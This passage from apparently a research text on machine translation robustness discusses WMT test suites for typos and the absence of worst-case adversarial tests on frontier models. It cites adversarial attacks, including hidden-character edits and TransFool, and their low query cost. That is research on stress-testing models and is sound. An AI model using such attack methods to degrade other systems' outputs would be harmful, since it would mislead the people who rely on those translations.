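Bawden and Sagot first used their set in 2023 to analyse the systems entered at WMT, as one of its test suites. Outside researchers contribute these extra texts to examine one aspect of translation, and score the results themselves. WMT (2026) ran the test suites for the eighth year in a row and now lets contributors specify the prompt. Participants translate the extra texts along with the main ones, so the test suites are a practical way to run controlled typo tests on each year's systems.

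A small average loss on random typos is little evidence of how a system handles the worst case. There appears to be no published test that searches for the most damaging meaning-preserving edits against a late-2026 frontier model used as a translator. The closest result is for Gemini 3 Flash, which lost quality on texts from Adversarial Translation Optimization, but that method is allowed to change what a sentence means.

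Cost is unlikely to prevent tests of these attacks on current models. The search for hidden characters by Boucher and colleagues needed only a system's output and about 350 translations per sentence, and TransFool needed 27 queries to the system under attack. Anyone with ordinary paid access to a current model could run either method on a few hundred sentences and compare the result with the same number of random edits.
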